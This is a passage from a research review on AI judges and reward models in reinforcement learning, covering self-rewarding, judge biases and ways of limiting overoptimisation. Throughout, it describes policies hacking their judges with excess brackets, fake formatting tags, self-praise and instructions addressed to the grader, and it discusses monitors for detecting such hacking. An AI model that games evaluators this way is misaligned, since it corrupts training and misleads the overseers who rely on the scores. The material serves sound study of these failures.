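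Kenton and colleagues also found that more debate can partly make up for a weaker judge. Letting the solver reply to the critic raised accuracy with the weakened judge almost to the level of the standard judge with a single critique, but it gave no advantage with the standard judge. Separating the effect of the judge's quality from the effect of the capability gap between judge and policy would take several judges and several policies, including policies clearly stronger than some of the judges, all trained with the same method.

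### Making the judge answer first

A judge that has seen a solution may follow its reasoning instead of checking it. Zhou tested this with wrong answers from the self-trained policy. The judge accepted 71.9% of them when instructed to solve the problem and then compare answers, but 1.2% when it had to commit to its own answer before using the policy's. When the second method was used as the training reward, the rate of accepting wrong answers stayed at zero.

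The reason is simple. If the judge reaches its answer independently and accepts only an exact match, it can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake:

$$\text{FPR}\;\le\;1-\text{the judge's own accuracy}$$

The judge in this experiment would have been wrong about 7% of the time. Combining several judges that had all seen the solution helped much less. Even when Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges all had to agree to accept an answer, they accepted 55% of the wrong answers, because the same plausible mistakes misled all three.

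This remedy works best when the judge can already solve the problems, but a judge is least necessary then. It could write the example answers itself, and Sharma and colleagues found that imitating a stronger model can work as well as learning from its judgments. If the policy is better than the judge, exact matching rejects correct answers whenever the judge is wrong. Exact matching also doesn't work for essays, which have no single final answer.

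### Penalties on the policy's updates

Developers can also leave the judge alone and change the update. The usual remedy is the KL penalty. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback and Verifiable Rewards*, propose penalising the size of the gradient instead:

$$\max_{\phi}\;\mathbb{E}[r]-\gamma\,\big\|\nabla_{\phi}\,\mathbb{E}[r]\big\|^2$$

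φ is the policy's weights, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. A large gradient means that a small change in the weights would change the reward a lot. The researchers argue that hacks often occur at narrow peaks in the reward, where a particular arrangement of symbols suddenly earns a high score, while genuine quality changes more gradually. The penalty steers training towards flatter regions, where they expect the judge to be more accurate. They estimate the penalty's effect by computing the gradient, shifting the weights slightly in that direction, and comparing the new gradient with the original.

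They trained Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K with either a rule-based checker or a 1.5B Qwen2.5 judge. The final test accuracies were:

| Method | 0.5B policy, checker | 0.5B policy, judge | 1.5B policy, checker | 1.5B policy, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 52.1% | 20.7% | 72.9% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 24.2% | 72.4% | 55.5% |
| Gradient penalty | 56.2% | 41.0% | 75.7% | 67.8% |

Without a penalty, training against the judge made the larger policy's accuracy collapse from its starting point of 37.5%. The KL penalty prevented this, and the gradient penalty worked better still, but with either one, training against the judge was less effective than training against the checker. With the gradient penalty, the smaller policy reached about the same accuracy using the 1.5B judge as it did using a 4B judge without the penalty, and training took 84 minutes instead of 88.

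The comparison with the KL penalty is less certain than it appears in the table. The researchers didn't tune the strength of either penalty for these runs, but they tried two learning rates for the gradient penalty. The results for the larger policy come from single runs. In a separate test on general instructions, where they tuned both penalties, the gradient penalty's advantage was smaller for two of three model sizes. The smallest model won 18.5% of comparisons when trained with the gradient penalty and 16.9% with the KL penalty. The next model won 29.2% and 27.6%, and the largest won 59.2% and 52.8%. The same GPT model supplied the preferences for training and judged the results.

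Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty acted much like early stopping, and Liu and colleagues found that it didn't prevent hacking. The 1.5B policy's rescue fits Gao's finding, since accuracy without a penalty peaked early and then collapsed. A penalty that slows drift can keep a policy near that peak for a run of fixed length, but the policy is still rewarded just as much for exploiting the judge's errors. Wang used no KL penalty, so a developer who uses one might see slower hacking than Wang reports.

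Unlike the other judges, the one in Ackermann and colleagues' experiment could see the correct answer. It only had to compare the policy's answer with the true one, yet the policy still misled it with excess brackets and invented formatting tags. These tricks are consistent with a narrow peak in the reward. The researchers acknowledge that the gradient penalty could fail, or even encourage hacking, if the judge is wrong across a broad, flat region, though they saw no such case in their experiments. Wang's weakest judges accepted about 99% of wrong answers by the end, most of them fluent solutions with ordinary errors, and the gradient penalty has not been tested on mistakes of that kind.

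## Experiments that run several rounds

In nearly all the experiments described so far, the judge stayed frozen while a policy trained against it. The argument for compounding gains also requires the judge to improve between rounds and this improvement to cause some of the policy's later progress. To test this, an experiment has to measure the judge after each round and compare the results with those of a run without the improved judge.

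The source of new information also matters. If people or a stronger model label fresh answers in every round, the system keeps getting information from outside. A self-rewarding model has only what it learned in earlier training and whatever its developers add between rounds, though they often add more than the term "self-rewarding" suggests.

### Two rounds of self-rewarding

The experiment that introduced self-rewarding language models is now mainly of historical interest. In 2024, Yuan and colleagues trained Llama 2 70B, which newer models have since overtaken. They first fine-tuned it on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of judging answers. People had ranked the answers in these examples but had not graded them, so an earlier fine-tuned version of the model wrote grades and justifications. The researchers kept those that put the answers in the same order as people had.

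In each round, Llama 2-Chat 70B, a separate, fixed model, wrote new prompts. The policy wrote several answers to each prompt and graded them out of five. It was then trained with DPO on pairs of its best and worst answers, using 3,964 pairs in the first round and 6,942 in the second. The updated policy wrote and graded the answers in the next round.

Yuan and colleagues count the fine-tuned starting model as their first iteration, so their three iterations contain only two rounds of self-rewarding.

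| Stage | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | Judge's agreement with human rankings | Average answer length (characters) | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on human answers only | – | 65.1% | – | 50.7% |
| Starting model, with judging examples added | 9.9% | 78.7% | 1,092 | 60.3% |
| After one round | 15.4% | 80.4% | 1,552 | 59.3% |
| After two rounds | 20.4% | 81.7% | 2,552 | 57.7% |

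The model's writing improved by about five points in each round. In direct comparisons, the policy after one round beat the starting model 55.5% of the time, lost 11.7% of the time and tied the rest. The policy after two rounds beat the one-round policy 47.7% of the time and lost 12.5% of the time. Two rounds are too few to show whether the gains were steady or already shrinking.

Most of the model's improvement as a judge came from the human-ranked examples, which raised its accuracy by 13.6 points. The two rounds of self-rewarding added 1.7 and 1.3 points, and with only 541 test examples, differences that small could be chance. The share of answers with full marks that people had also ranked first rose from 41.5% to 44.3%, then fell to 43.2%. The wording of the grading instructions affected accuracy far more than either round. With a different five-point scale, the accuracy of the model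 trained only on human answers was 26.6% instead of 65.1%.

The model saw no new judging examples after the start. Yuan and colleagues suggest that its judging improved because it became better at following instructions in general. Even if the improvement was real, it can't explain much of the second round's gain. In the toy model of repeated rounds, raising the judge's accuracy (p) from 78.7% to 80.4% increases its edge over a coin toss (2p − 1) from 0.574 to 0.608, so the second round would have gained only about 6% more than with the original judge. The main results don't include a run in which the original judge graded both rounds, which would have tested this directly.

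GPT-4 picked the winners in these comparisons and may have done so partly by length. The average answer grew by 42% in the first round and 64% in the second, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that this could have affected the win rates. They also compared answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model had written each answer, and their preferences agreed with GPT-4's ordering of the models. The models made no comparable progress on tests with known answers. Over the two rounds, accuracy fell by 2.6 points on GSM8K and from 57.5% to 53.1% on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. It stayed at 69% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Yuan and colleagues point out that their training prompts had little to do with these tests.

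The gains were smallest in mathematics and logical reasoning. Yuan and colleagues conclude that their method mainly lets models "better utilize their existing knowledge", which is close to what the later theory of sharpening describes.

The process also had outside help after the initial fine-tuning. In each round, the researchers saved the policy every 200 steps and used Claude 2, another company's model, to compare its answers with those from the previous save. These comparisons helped them decide when to stop, which would tend to end a round before overoptimisation did much damage. A developer who relied entirely on the policy's own grades wouldn't have this protection.

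### Training the judge as well

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), a follow-up from Meta, Berkeley and New York University, observes that the gains from self-rewarding level off quickly. It suggests that this happens because the training improves the model's answers but improves its judging only by accident. It proposes giving the model a third role, as a "meta-judge" that assesses its own judgements. The experiments trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and used GPT-4 as the main evaluator, so these scores are also dated.

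In each round, the model writes seven answers to each of 5,000 prompts and grades every answer 11 times, explaining its reasoning each time. The average grades determine which answers form a training pair. For each prompt, the researchers also take the answer whose 11 grades vary most. The meta-judge compares the written judgements of that answer two at a time, reads each pair in both orders, and decides which judgement applies the grading instructions more accurately. The researchers convert its choices into Elo scores. The judgements with the highest and lowest scores become a DPO pair, which trains the model to judge.

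The researchers also changed how they paired the answers, because judges tend to favour long ones. Any answer counts as one of the best if its score is at least

$$(1-\rho)\,S_{\max}+\rho\,S_{\min}$$

where S_max and S_min are the highest and lowest scores for that prompt and ρ is a setting between 0 and 1. The shortest of these answers becomes the winner. If the scores run from 2.5 to 4.5 and ρ is 0.4, the threshold is 3.7, so a concise answer with a score of 3.8 would win over a long one with 4.5. A corresponding rule makes the longest of the low-scoring answers the loser. With these rules, the average length stayed close to 2,000 characters through all four rounds.

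For comparison, the researchers ran ordinary self-rewarding with the same kind of length control. The win rates below are against GPT-4 Turbo and are statistically corrected for length. To measure how well each model judged, the researchers had it pick the best and worst of seven answers from the original Llama model, and GPT-4 then compared the two.

| Stage | Win rate, self-rewarding | Win rate, meta-rewarding | Agreement with GPT-4, self-rewarding | Agreement with GPT-4, meta-rewarding |
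|---|---|---|---|---|
| After fine-tuning on judging examples | 25.5% | 25.5% | 61.7% | 61.7% |
| Round 1 | 26.9% | 27.9% | 55.2% | 60.1% |
| Round 2 | 30.4% | 32.7% | 54.9% | 61.6% |
| Round 3 | 34.9% | 35.5% | 61.1% | 63.4% |
| Round 4 | 35.5% | 39.4% | 64.4% | 64.5% |

The win rates may support training the judge less than they seem to. Meta-rewarding gained 4.0 points in the fourth round, while ordinary self-rewarding gained only 0.6. The two systems had been almost level after the third round, so nearly all of meta-rewarding's final lead appeared in the fourth. But the researchers had trained the judge only in the first two rounds, and by the fourth the two models were equally good judges on this test.

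A second test used 170 pairs of answers on which GPT-4 gave the same verdict whichever answer came first. The meta-rewarding model agreed with 57.4% of these verdicts after four rounds, compared with 53.0% for the self-rewarding model and 56.0% for the original Llama model. Guessing would give 50%, and with 170 pairs the margin of error is about seven points. Agreement with human rankings rose at first, but the improvement didn't last. The policies clearly earned higher win rates, but there is little evidence that better judging caused the increase.

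Part of meta-rewarding's final lead might come from the length rule, since ρ was 0.4 for meta-rewarding in the last round and 0.1 for self-rewarding. However, raising ρ to 0.3 for self-rewarding increased its win rate only to 35.8%. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of harder prompts, meta-rewarding finished at 29.1% and self-rewarding at 27.3%. Each score has a margin of error of about two points, so the difference could be chance.

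The meta-judge also developed a severe bias towards higher grades, preferring the judgement with the higher grade 63% of the time at first and 98% after one round of training. When two judgements gave the same grade, its preference for whichever came first rose from 48% to 88%. Training on such choices teaches the judge to be generous, and its average grade rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5. As the grades approached the maximum, they distinguished less between answers. The judge also began to give grades such as 4.75 and 4.9, which partly offset this, even though its instructions called for whole numbers.

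The researchers say the position bias hindered further improvement in the third round. The meta-judge had the same weights as the judge it assessed, and no outside evidence could correct either. Kimi K2's self-critique, in contrast, keeps updating its judge with results from checkable tasks.

Using a larger outside judge doesn't always help. When the researchers chose the training pairs with Starling-RM-34B, a reward model about four times the policy's size, the win rate after one round was 24.6%, compared with 27.9% when they used the policy's own grades. They suspect that Starling was biased towards long answers.

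### Fresh labels in every round

The usual alternative to self-rewarding is to collect new preferences over the latest policy's answers, retrain the reward model and then train the policy again. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested whether this stops overoptimisation or only delays it. They ran four rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy and reward models of 70 or 160 million parameters. A 7-billion-parameter reward model served as the gold standard in place of human labellers.

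In each round, the latest policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts, and the gold standard marked the better one in each pair. The researchers trained a new reward model on these labels, then trained a policy against it for 6,000 steps, with only a weak KL penalty. Every 300 steps, they measured quality by the gold standard on 2,000 unseen prompts. They repeated nearly every configuration eight times with different random seeds, and varied three parts of the process:

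| Choice | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Labels for the reward model | Newest only; a fixed-size sample from all rounds; all labels pooled | Pooling worked best |
| Source of the reward | Newest reward model; average score from all of them; lowest score from any; one model with averaged weights | Little difference with the smaller reward models |
| Policy's starting point | Original fine-tuned policy; last round's policy; a blend of earlier policies | Starting again from the original was most reliable |

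Overoptimisation became less severe over the rounds. In the first round, the policy's gold-standard score fell below zero once its KL divergence from the original passed about 200. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the original still scored above zero at that distance, however the researchers combined the labels. But for most methods the gains faded after about three rounds, as the formula from Gao and colleagues had suggested. Some overoptimisation remained under every combination of choices.

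Pooling could help in two ways, because later reward models learn from more labels and from more recent answers. More labels alone might explain much of the improvement, since the pool grew from 1,000 labels to 4,000, and Gao and colleagues had found that their reward models did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000. However, reward models that used only the newest 1,000 labels also trained much better policies in the fourth round than in the first. The number of labels was the same, so that improvement must have come from using labels on the more recent policy's answers. Pooling the labels improved the policies further.

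The results for the policy's starting point complicate the argument that gains compound. In the most successful configuration, Wolf and colleagues used each trained policy to write answers for labelling and then discarded it, so only the labels and what the reward model could learn from them accumulated.

When each policy instead continued from the last one, damage from early rounds persisted. These policies overoptimised again in the second round, and their average gold-standard score never rose above zero in the third or fourth. The researchers attribute this to prolonged training making the policy's answers less varied, which leaves fewer distinct answers to choose between in later rounds. Blending the last policy's weights with earlier ones produced steady improvement on average, but the worst runs still didn't recover. Yuan and colleagues' self-rewarding model and its meta-rewarding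 successor also continue from the previous policy each round. They may have avoided the same problem because DPO on a few thousand pairs changes the policy much less.

Some of these results changed when the reward models had 160 million parameters instead of 70 million. Using the average or the lowest score from all the reward models came close to matching pooled labels by the fourth round. Blended policies also improved, and the researchers think that with more rounds they might catch up with policies that restart from the original.

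Average scores did not show the whole problem, because a reward model can agree with the gold standard on average and still be wrong about the highest-scoring answers, which the policy learns to produce. Wolf and colleagues therefore compared the full distribution of each reward model's scores with the gold standard's. In every round, the two distributions diverged again once the policy's answers became very different from those in the training data. New labels made the reward model reliable on a wider range of answers, but it still failed outside that range.

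The improvement depended on 1,000 new labels in each round, which were correct by definition because the same 7B model produced them and measured the policy's quality. A self-rewarding model has no such source of correct labels, so these results don't establish that its own verdicts would reduce overoptimisation in the same way. Even with error-free labels, though, progress can fade within a few rounds. The policy and reward models were tiny by current standards, and progress might last longer in a larger system.

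### Updating the judge without new labels

Retraining a reward model from scratch and collecting labels are both expensive. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) propose R2M, a method that updates the reward model at every training step without new labels. It gives the reward model access to the policy's hidden states, which are the numbers the policy computes internally as it processes a text. A small added module combines these with what the reward model computes from the answer. R2M updates only this module and the reward model's final scoring layer.

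The reward model produces its own training labels. It scores a group of answers to one prompt, treats the highest-scoring answer as the winner and the lowest-scoring one as the loser, and learns to widen the gap between their scores. A second loss term spreads out the scores across the whole group, because they tend to bunch together as the policy's answers become more alike.

The researchers trained policies with GRPO to compare R2M with several simpler alternatives. The dialogue columns give length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, and the last column gives raw win rates for summaries of Reddit posts.

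| Reward model | Llama 3 8B, dialogue | Qwen2.5 3B, dialogue | Pythia 2.8B, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 29.5% | 22.7% | 75.2% |
| Given extra training on preference data beforehand | 31.5% | 22.9% | 66.3% |
| Scoring layer updated on its own verdicts | 32.0% | 23.5% | 67.0% |
| Hidden states added, no updates | 25.6% | 17.4% | 51.1% |
| Hidden states added and updated on its own verdicts (R2M) | 35.6% | 25.8% | 81.0% |

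When the reward model learned from its own verdicts without the hidden states, the policies improved slightly at dialogue and became considerably worse at summarising. This is roughly what one would expect if the training only made the reward model more confident in its existing verdicts. With the hidden states, the gains were larger and appeared in all three settings. The reward model's accuracy on preference labels that R2M never trained on also rose, from 72.3% to 77.4% with the Qwen policy and 78.6% with the Llama policy. This accuracy is better evidence than the rising rewards the paper also reports, because a reward model that changes during training can give higher scores without the answers getting any better.

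This process adds no new facts about the world, but it does give the reward model information from the policy's hidden states. The two models were trained differently, so those states may contain knowledge that the reward model lacks. Huang, Xia and colleagues found that hidden states in the policy's deeper layers were more similar for two answers with the same preference label than for two with different labels. In a related experiment, they replaced the hidden states with random noise, and the Llama policy did worse than with an ordinary frozen reward model.

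The part of the loss that spreads out the scores could also amplify the reward model's mistakes. The researchers argue that it won't, because errors in the scores cancel out over many examples, but their derivation assumes that the errors are random and average zero. If the reward model consistently gave extra points for confident language, for example, widening the gaps between scores would strengthen that preference along with the justified ones. The results also come from continuous training runs of limited length, so they don't show whether the reward model would keep improving if developers repeated the process with each new generation of models.

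### Other models and new questions

Another way to bring in information is to let several models judge one another. *Co-RL* (Li, 2026) trains a group of models at the same time and rewards each one according to its peers' outputs. The models share no weights, and they are less likely to make the same mistakes because they differ in family and size and the training problems are reworded for each. Li reports average gains of 3.0% to 8.6% on seven text benchmarks without using correct answers in training, and finds that more varied groups do better and are less prone to collapse. The peers' outputs give each model a check that its own verdicts couldn't provide, but they can't correct a mistake that the whole group shares. Such mistakes were common in Zhou's mathematics experiment, even among judges from three different families.

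Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Questioning the Questions*, studied why reasoning models that train on self-generated mathematics questions can get worse over successive rounds. They found that a growing share of the questions were invalid. A common filter, which keeps only questions that the model answers consistently, raised the proportion of invalid questions in the training data. The questions also became repetitive, and checks for similar wording missed those that expressed the same problem in different words.

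Their remedy, R-Quest, first trains the solver to recognise and reject invalid questions. A copy of the original model then compares pairs of questions to check whether they really differ. This copy is frozen so that it can't drift along with the model in training. Yuan and colleagues had a similar safeguard in 2024, since a fixed model wrote their prompts.

### Rewards with no criteria

*Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) removed nearly every outside constraint. The October 2026 experiment trained Qwen3.5-2B with GRPO on 2,400 prompts, most of them about the model itself, including questions about its feelings, AI risk and moral dilemmas. After each answer, the model chose its own reward from 0 to 9 without any criteria. In half of the 60 runs, it was asked only to grade the response. In the other half, it was told that it was being trained and could use this chance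 to shape itself, and was then asked, "What reward do you want to give yourself from 0 to 9?"

The model was directly rewarded for naming any valid number, high or low. But that number became the reward for the answer before it, so training favoured answers that led the model to rate itself highly. Because the policy and the judge shared weights, each of the 600 training steps was in effect a very short round.

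All the runs started from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order, but they produced models that behaved very differently. Some claimed human-like feelings or expressed love for the universe. One became a Party loyalist, and another produced nonsensical strings of hyphenated words. One learned to praise its own work in its answers: "Here is a complete and well-structured draft and a full Band 10/10." Before training, the model always identified itself as Qwen3.5, made by Alibaba. Afterwards, the identities given by the trained models included Llama-3 and the Guardian Angel of China.

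GRPO may help explain how small differences grew so large. The untrained model tended to rate itself highly. Asked to grade 248 of its own answers, it gave a single number 71 times, and 42 of those were nines. If 15 of the 16 answers to a prompt receive a nine and one receives an eight, the standard formula gives the lower-rated answer an advantage of −3.87 and each of the others +0.26. A one-point difference, perhaps due to chance, therefore pushes the policy strongly away from one answer. This also changes how the model rates its next answers, and there is no gold standard to bring different runs back towards the same behaviour.

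Zhong found that most of the trained models were self-consistent across different questions. This fits the convergence theorem for self-rewarding, which guarantees growing self-consistency but not correctness. However, most of the prompts had no clear right or wrong answer, so the experiment shows how far the reward can drift when almost nothing constrains it. It doesn't show how self-rewarding would behave on mathematics or summaries.

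Many of the trained models also claimed to be conscious or to have feelings, and a few claimed to be suffering, whereas the untrained model always denied all three. Zhong warns that many of the trained models had started answering "Yes" to almost any question, and reanalysed the results without those that did so excessively. Zhong also calls the work "mostly a toy project" and says a model this small probably has no moral status. Zhong did not test most of the design choices separately, so it is unclear how much of the drift came from the missing criteria and how much from the small model, the unusual prompts or the training settings.

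## Measured biases of AI judges and whether training exploits them

Zhong's models drifted because almost nothing constrained their reward. Most AI judges, by contrast, follow a prompt or a rubric. Researchers can test these judges for particular errors without training a policy, but whether training exploits an error also depends on what the policy writes.

### Self-preference

A judge that picks its own answer over another model's may be biased, or its answer may be better. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate these explanations by comparing answers of equal quality. Twenty models each answered 100 questions, and two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer from 0 to 10. The researchers treated two answers to the same question as equal if their average scores differed by at most 0.25.

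Each of the 20 models then judged pairs of equal answers that included its own. It saw every pair in both orders, and a choice counted only if it was the same both times. The researchers compared the result with a baseline from equal pairs written by two other models, in which they designated one answer as the target:

$$\text{self-preference}=\text{rate of choosing its own answer}-\text{rate of choosing the target}$$

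LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74.1% of pairs, against a baseline of 43.4%, so its self-preference was 30.7 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own answer less often than its baseline, at 19.3% against 42.2%. Eight models significantly favoured their own answers, nine significantly favoured those of other models, and three showed no significant bias. The bias was not clearly related to the quality of a model's answers. It was near zero for one version of DeepSeek-V3 and 22.6 points for a later one, so a developer can't assume that a new version of a judge has the same biases as the old one.

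The measurement is less precise than these figures suggest. GPT-5's and Gemini's scores for the same answer differed by an average of 0.54 points, twice the margin used to define equal quality. Three human experts sorted 1,000 answers into groups of similar quality, and their groups matched the automatic classification for 79.8% of pairs, though the researchers had deliberately chosen close cases.

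The baseline also corrects for less than Yang and colleagues intend. Either answer in a third-party pair can be the target, so the baseline is half the share of pairs on which the judge gives a consistent verdict. It therefore corrects for verdicts that change with the order of the answers, but not for a style that the judge both prefers and writes in. For example, a judge that prefers long answers and writes long answers would appear to favour itself. *Beyond the Surface* (2025), which also uses other models as the gold standard, finds that the style of the answers affects self-preference.

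Yang and colleagues tested near-ties, so their results don't show whether a judge would also choose its own answer over a clearly better one, which would be a more serious fault. Self-preference has no direct effect when a policy grades only its own answers, because it wrote all the candidates. It matters when the two answers in a training pair come from different sources, as in Sharma and colleagues' experiments, where GPT-4 sometimes compared its own answers with those of the model in training.

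Changing the prompt can reduce self-preference. Yang and colleagues asked four models with strong self-preference to choose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took the majority choice. Self-preference fell by 31.5% on average, and the models remained about as good at recognising clearly better answers. Asking the models to explain their reasoning first sometimes slightly increased the bias.

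### Preference leakage between related models

A judge may also favour a model trained on the judge's own answers. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts. They fine-tuned copies of a small "student" model on each set of answers, then had the three large models judge the students against one another.

The leakage score measures how far a student's win rate with its own teacher as judge exceeds its average win rate across the two judges. If the student's win rate is 60% with its teacher as judge and 40% with the other judge, the average is 50%, and the teacher's figure is 10 percentage points, or 20%, higher. The score is the mean of this percentage excess for the two students in a pair.

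| Relation between the judge and the model that wrote the training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Writer had itself learned from the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

These figures come from Mistral 7B students of GPT-4o and Gemini. The effect was close to zero between GPT-4o and Llama, for both Mistral students and larger Qwen ones, and every large score in the main experiment involved Gemini.

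The judges don't seem to recognise their students' answers. When Li and colleagues asked them to, their accuracy was close to chance. A small classifier trained for the task identified the right student 82.4% of the time, so the answers did carry traces of their teachers. Rewriting answers to remove their style lowered the leakage score for GPT and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing their formatting lowered it to 9.8%.

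Leakage also depends on how the student is trained. When Li and colleagues trained students by DPO on the large models' preferences instead of on their answers, the leakage score was only 5.2%. Students apparently pick up less of a judge's taste from its verdicts than from its written answers, at least in a single round with one pair of models.

This kind of leakage may have favoured the imitators in Sharma and colleagues' comparison, which used GPT-4 as the judge. Li and colleagues tested different models, so we can't tell from their figures how much of that result is due to leakage.

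### Shared mistakes

Using an unrelated judge helps only if it makes different mistakes. Two accurate models will agree most of the time even if their errors have nothing in common, so a measure of shared error has to subtract the agreement expected by chance. In its simplest form,

$$k=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

where c_obs is the share of questions that both models get right or both get wrong, and c_exp is the share expected if their errors were independent. Two models with 90% accuracy would both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so c_exp is 82%. If they actually coincide on 91%, k is 0.5. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, refine this measure so that two different wrong answers count as disagreement and the models' probabilities count as well as their final choices.

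They then asked nine judges to mark answers to 8,707 difficult questions without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's. Yet Llama was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the questions, by 51% to 41%. Part of the pattern arises because more accurate models also tend to resemble a strong judge. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and score was still 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge.

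Goel and colleagues also trained larger models on labels from smaller ones that had specialised in the task. The larger models improved more on tasks where the two models' mistakes were less alike. The correlation between this similarity and improvement was −0.85, or −0.35 after allowing for the models' difference in accuracy. The labels were answers to questions, not judgments of the larger models' outputs, so this is only indirect evidence about AI judges. But it suggests that a supervising model contributes most where it has learned something that the model it trains hasn't.

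Such differences may be shrinking. Goel and colleagues found that, among 130 models, more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same trend, and also finds that models are more similar when they share a developer or base architecture. Both results predate the current generation of models. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (September 2026) compared language models with specialised models that also score answers against rubrics. The language models repeated nearly all of one specialised model's confident errors, even with high reasoning effort. Some of these may not be errors in the usual sense, because human raters also disagreed on some cases and may have followed conventions that the rubric left out.

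Shared errors do more harm in training than random ones because they pull the policy steadily towards the answers the judge favours. They are also hard to detect. Suppose a training judge and a separate evaluator each accept 20% of flawed answers, and training rewards the ones the judge accepts. The evaluator will catch 80% of those rewarded flawed answers if its mistakes are independent of the judge's, but none if their mistakes are identical, even though both models are equally accurate in either case.

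A panel of judges has the same limitation. If three judges are each right 80% of the time, their majority vote is right 89.6% of the time when their errors are independent, but only 80% when they all err on the same answers.

### A judge tuned on a small sample

Developers often adjust a judge's instructions until its scores match those of people. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes a September 2026 case in which this worked on a small sample but failed on a larger one. The judge rated the quality of computer code from 1 to 5. After tuning on 15 directories of code, it exactly matched the reference label 80% of the time. On the full set of 54 directories, the same prompt matched only 51.9% of the time.

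If the 54 include the original 15, the judge matched about 16 of the remaining 39, or 41%. Tuning the judge to the original sample could explain the drop, but the labels also changed. Senior engineers had rated only 15 directories, and a model calibrated to their ratings had labelled the other 39, so the lower figure mostly measures agreement with another AI system. The 80% was also imprecise, because with 12 matches out of 15, the true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 55% to 93%.

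Over four revisions of the rubric, which added stricter definitions, score caps and verification steps, agreement on the full set never rose above its initial 46.3% and ended at 42.6%. It reached 51.9% only when Wahi made the judge write its reasons before its score. Wahi's judge was a frontier model, so this result fits Zhang and colleagues' suggestion that explaining first helps only judges that reason well.

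Calibration can also go out of date as the models under evaluation change. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an automated judge that opens finished work in real applications and inspects it as a client would. The researchers calibrated it on earlier models but still consider human judges necessary. In one recent submission, for example, GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, while the 3D model that the picture supposedly showed was malformed.

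### Quality, bias and noise

Measuring a bias doesn't show how much damage it will do in training. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, published a framework for studying this in June 2026. They write the judge's score for an answer y as

$$J(y)=r_{\text{true}}(y)+B(y)+\epsilon$$

where r_true is the answer's real quality, B is the judge's bias and ε is random noise. In their definition, reward hacking occurs when training raises the average of B while average quality stays level or falls.

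Normally nobody can observe these terms separately, so the researchers added a bias of their own. One judge scored each answer against a rubric, and a second checked for a chosen feature, which earned the answer a bonus of 0.5. An answer with the feature and a rubric score of 0.4 would therefore total 0.9 and beat an answer that scored 0.6 without it. The features were particular words, phrases of blessing, praise for the answer itself and a rigid format.

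The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on instruction-following and healthcare questions, with one bias per run. Reward hacking appeared in six of the eight settings, but at very different times:

| Task | Bias | Early association with quality (odds ratio) | Step at which hacking began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Instructions | Format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
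| Healthcare | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Healthcare | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Healthcare | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 |

The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in good and bad answers during the first 60 steps. A value below 1 means it was more common in bad ones. Within each task, hacking began sooner when the odds ratio was higher. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on real quality then reinforces the feature along with everything else in a good answer. Six runs can show only a rough pattern, and the two settings without hacking may have needed more steps.

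Once hacking began, every feature except the rigid format usually spread quickly. The policy could produce the rigid format on request only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features. A policy can't exploit a bias faster than it learns to produce the feature the judge overrates.

The policy that learned to praise itself performed substantially worse. On a separate test of instruction-following, it scored 23.7, compared with 31.7 for the untrained policy and 33.3 for the policy trained without an added bias. On healthcare questions, the corresponding scores were 36.1, 42.8 and 47.4. But on Arena-Hard, where a language model picks the winners, the self-praising policy from the instruction task scored 10.5 and the one trained without the bias scored 8.5, so an AI evaluator could have ranked the worse policy higher.

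The researchers used the first judge's score as the measure of true quality, but that judge undoubtedly has biases too. A real bias is also unlikely to be a fixed bonus for a single feature. Results were similar when the researchers varied the bonus between 0.3 and 1.0, but they trained only one small policy.

The researchers knew when hacking began, so they could also test ways of detecting it. They built an AI agent that compared answers from different points in training and had access to the overall reward but not its two parts. Its estimates of when hacking began were off by an average of 20 steps. Simpler monitors that assessed each step separately missed the hacking in three of the six runs.

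### Predicting which errors a policy will exploit

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, November 2026) showed that developers can sometimes identify a dangerous judge error before training starts. The judges in the study compared a policy's answers to mathematics problems with the correct answers, yet sometimes accepted text that contained no solution, such as a lone symbol, a bare assertion of correctness or an instruction addressed to the grader.

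A policy can learn such a trick only if it produces the text and the judge accepts it. The researchers therefore multiply the two rates:

$$\text{exposure}=N\times\hat p\times\text{FPR}$$

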